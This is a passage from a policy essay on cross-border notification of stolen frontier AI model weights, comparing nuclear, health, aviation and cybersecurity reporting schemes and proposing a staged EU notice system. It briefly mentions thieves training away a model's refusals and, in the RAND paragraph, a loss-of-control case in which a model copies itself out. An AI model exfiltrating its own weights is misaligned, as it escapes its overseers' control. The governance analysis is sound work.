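The precedents support reporting an incident before it causes harm. In 2024 an American nuclear plant reported that a containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Laboratories must report an organism that escapes containment even if nobody came close to falling ill. A weight theft resembles such an escape because something that was supposed to be contained has got out.

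Whether the theft in the Finnish case would count under the definition depends on how the developer had argued that the model was safe. The theft would weaken an argument based on the model's refusals, because a thief can train them away. If the developer had instead argued that the model is bad at hacking, that claim would still hold after the theft, and the theft would be less dangerous. The definition therefore covers the thefts that matter most, provided the developer wrote a good document.

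That is a large condition because, as Ortega acknowledges, developers would have a reason to make as few claims as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency review the documents to make sure they contain certain broad claims. The proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would miss a theft of unreleased weights. It also involves only one government and has no step for notifying Ireland, Finland or anyone else.

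A further objection to the method is that Ortega shows that other dangerous industries have similar rules, but not that the rules would work for AI. Inspections, for example, would reveal less, because a theft leaves the original weights in place. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research (2025)* lists several other studies that draw lessons from the same industries.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)* considers reporting systems from aviation, vaccines, road safety and cybersecurity. In the US aviation system, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator. A similar intermediary might make AI developers more willing to report incidents. But such a system is most useful for finding patterns across many reports, while a single report of stolen weights has to lead to action within hours.

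*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over whether companies should have to report all AI incidents and near misses. Such a requirement could reveal dangers early but swamp the officials who have to read the reports, though thefts of frontier weights would add very few. The paper also cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were not known weight thefts, but the figure suggests that a regime should make it easy for staff to report problems.

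In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) look for ways to prepare international agreements before a crisis. Governments could draft a treaty now and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement, until they approve it. Existing organisations could also prepare procedures without waiting for a treaty. They suggest that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write a procedure for AI incidents that cross borders. In the Finnish case, such a procedure would at least give Ireland a reporting form and tell it where to send the report.

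The best objection to a notification scheme comes from the paper's own case studies. Chatham House finds that whether a crisis leads to effective action depends on how governments frame it, who has authority, whether channels already exist and whether the main countries' incentives align. A quiet theft with no victims may not look like a crisis to anyone. Just Security argues that the global response failed even when the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of children, which hardly anyone defends. But stopping a company from offering a product is harder than sending a warning, so that failure is only weak evidence against a notification scheme.

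RAND has also proposed emergency planning for AI in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The paper focuses on loss of control, so its proposals would suit a case where a model copies itself out better than one where a thief takes the weights with a stolen password.

### Testing a list of models with staged cyber notices

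A mixed design could take the list from health, the automatic warning from nuclear safety and the staff and stages from cybersecurity. One version would work like this:

1. Developers test every frontier model with its safeguards removed. Any model above an agreed danger threshold goes on the list, along with its training snapshots and later versions. A new model counts as listed until tests show that it is below the threshold.
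2. A developer that is reasonably certain of a breach involving a listed model has 24 hours to tell the response team in its main EU state and the team where the weights were stored. It attaches a description of the model that it wrote in advance.
3. The first team has another 24 hours to send a short notice to every participating country. It immediately gives the address of any server to the country where the server is.
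4. Fuller notices go to the teams that can use them, with updates at least every four weeks.
5. A senior official can withhold the notice from a particular country for 14 days at a time, and must renew the decision or let the notice go out.

In the original case, Ireland and Finland would know by 09:00 on Wednesday, and all participating countries by 09:00 on Thursday. This is up to a day slower than the nuclear model but two days faster than the health model's outer limit. The third country could receive the server's address on Wednesday, but by then the thief would have had four days to move the files, so the police might find only rental records and traces. The capability description would probably help more, because governments could use it to start protecting the kinds of software the model is best at attacking.

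An accidental leak would trigger the same duties, but the Irish team could publish the short notice straight away. If a state were suspected of the theft, the Irish official could leave out the third country and still warn everyone else. That would work only if no other recipient leaked the notice.

Drawing up the list would be harder than sending the notices. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) would limit immediate escalation to models that significantly increase the risk of misuse, when nobody has confirmed that the stolen copy is contained. Companies and governments could disagree about which models meet the first condition, so they should decide this before a theft. The second condition will nearly always hold, because a thief can keep a spare copy. Gomez and colleagues add that the conditions will need updating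 as AI changes, and cite the AI Act's annual review of banned practices as a precedent. Annual updates would be too slow because new models arrive every few months, which is why new models should be listed by default.

Governments might connect the threshold to wider work on "red lines", limits that AI should never cross. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes expert discussions that linked red lines to incident monitoring, because evidence from incidents can help refine the limits. For weight theft, this refinement would be slow, as there may be very few thefts to learn from.

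A published list could also help thieves choose a target. This matters little for released models, whose abilities are widely known, but a developer would object to revealing a model it was still training. The AI institutes could keep those entries confidential until a theft. They would then have to protect a list of the most valuable secret models, although the list would not contain the weights.

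Which countries take part is a more serious problem. An EU law could cover the Irish establishment and the Finnish data centre. But if the intruder had copied the same weights from a data centre in Texas, a duty to warn Europe would probably require American participation. The US government might prefer to warn its allies privately, which it can already do without accepting a deadline.

Finally, the list can't make a developer admit to a theft. Outsiders could at least check whether governments were using the system. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026 (2026)* grades countries' arrangements for AI incidents partly on whether they have published records of specific incidents since 2024. Participating countries could publish a yearly count of the notices they sent and how long each took. But if the developer in this case told nobody on Tuesday, the count would be zero, just as it would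 be if no theft had occurred.
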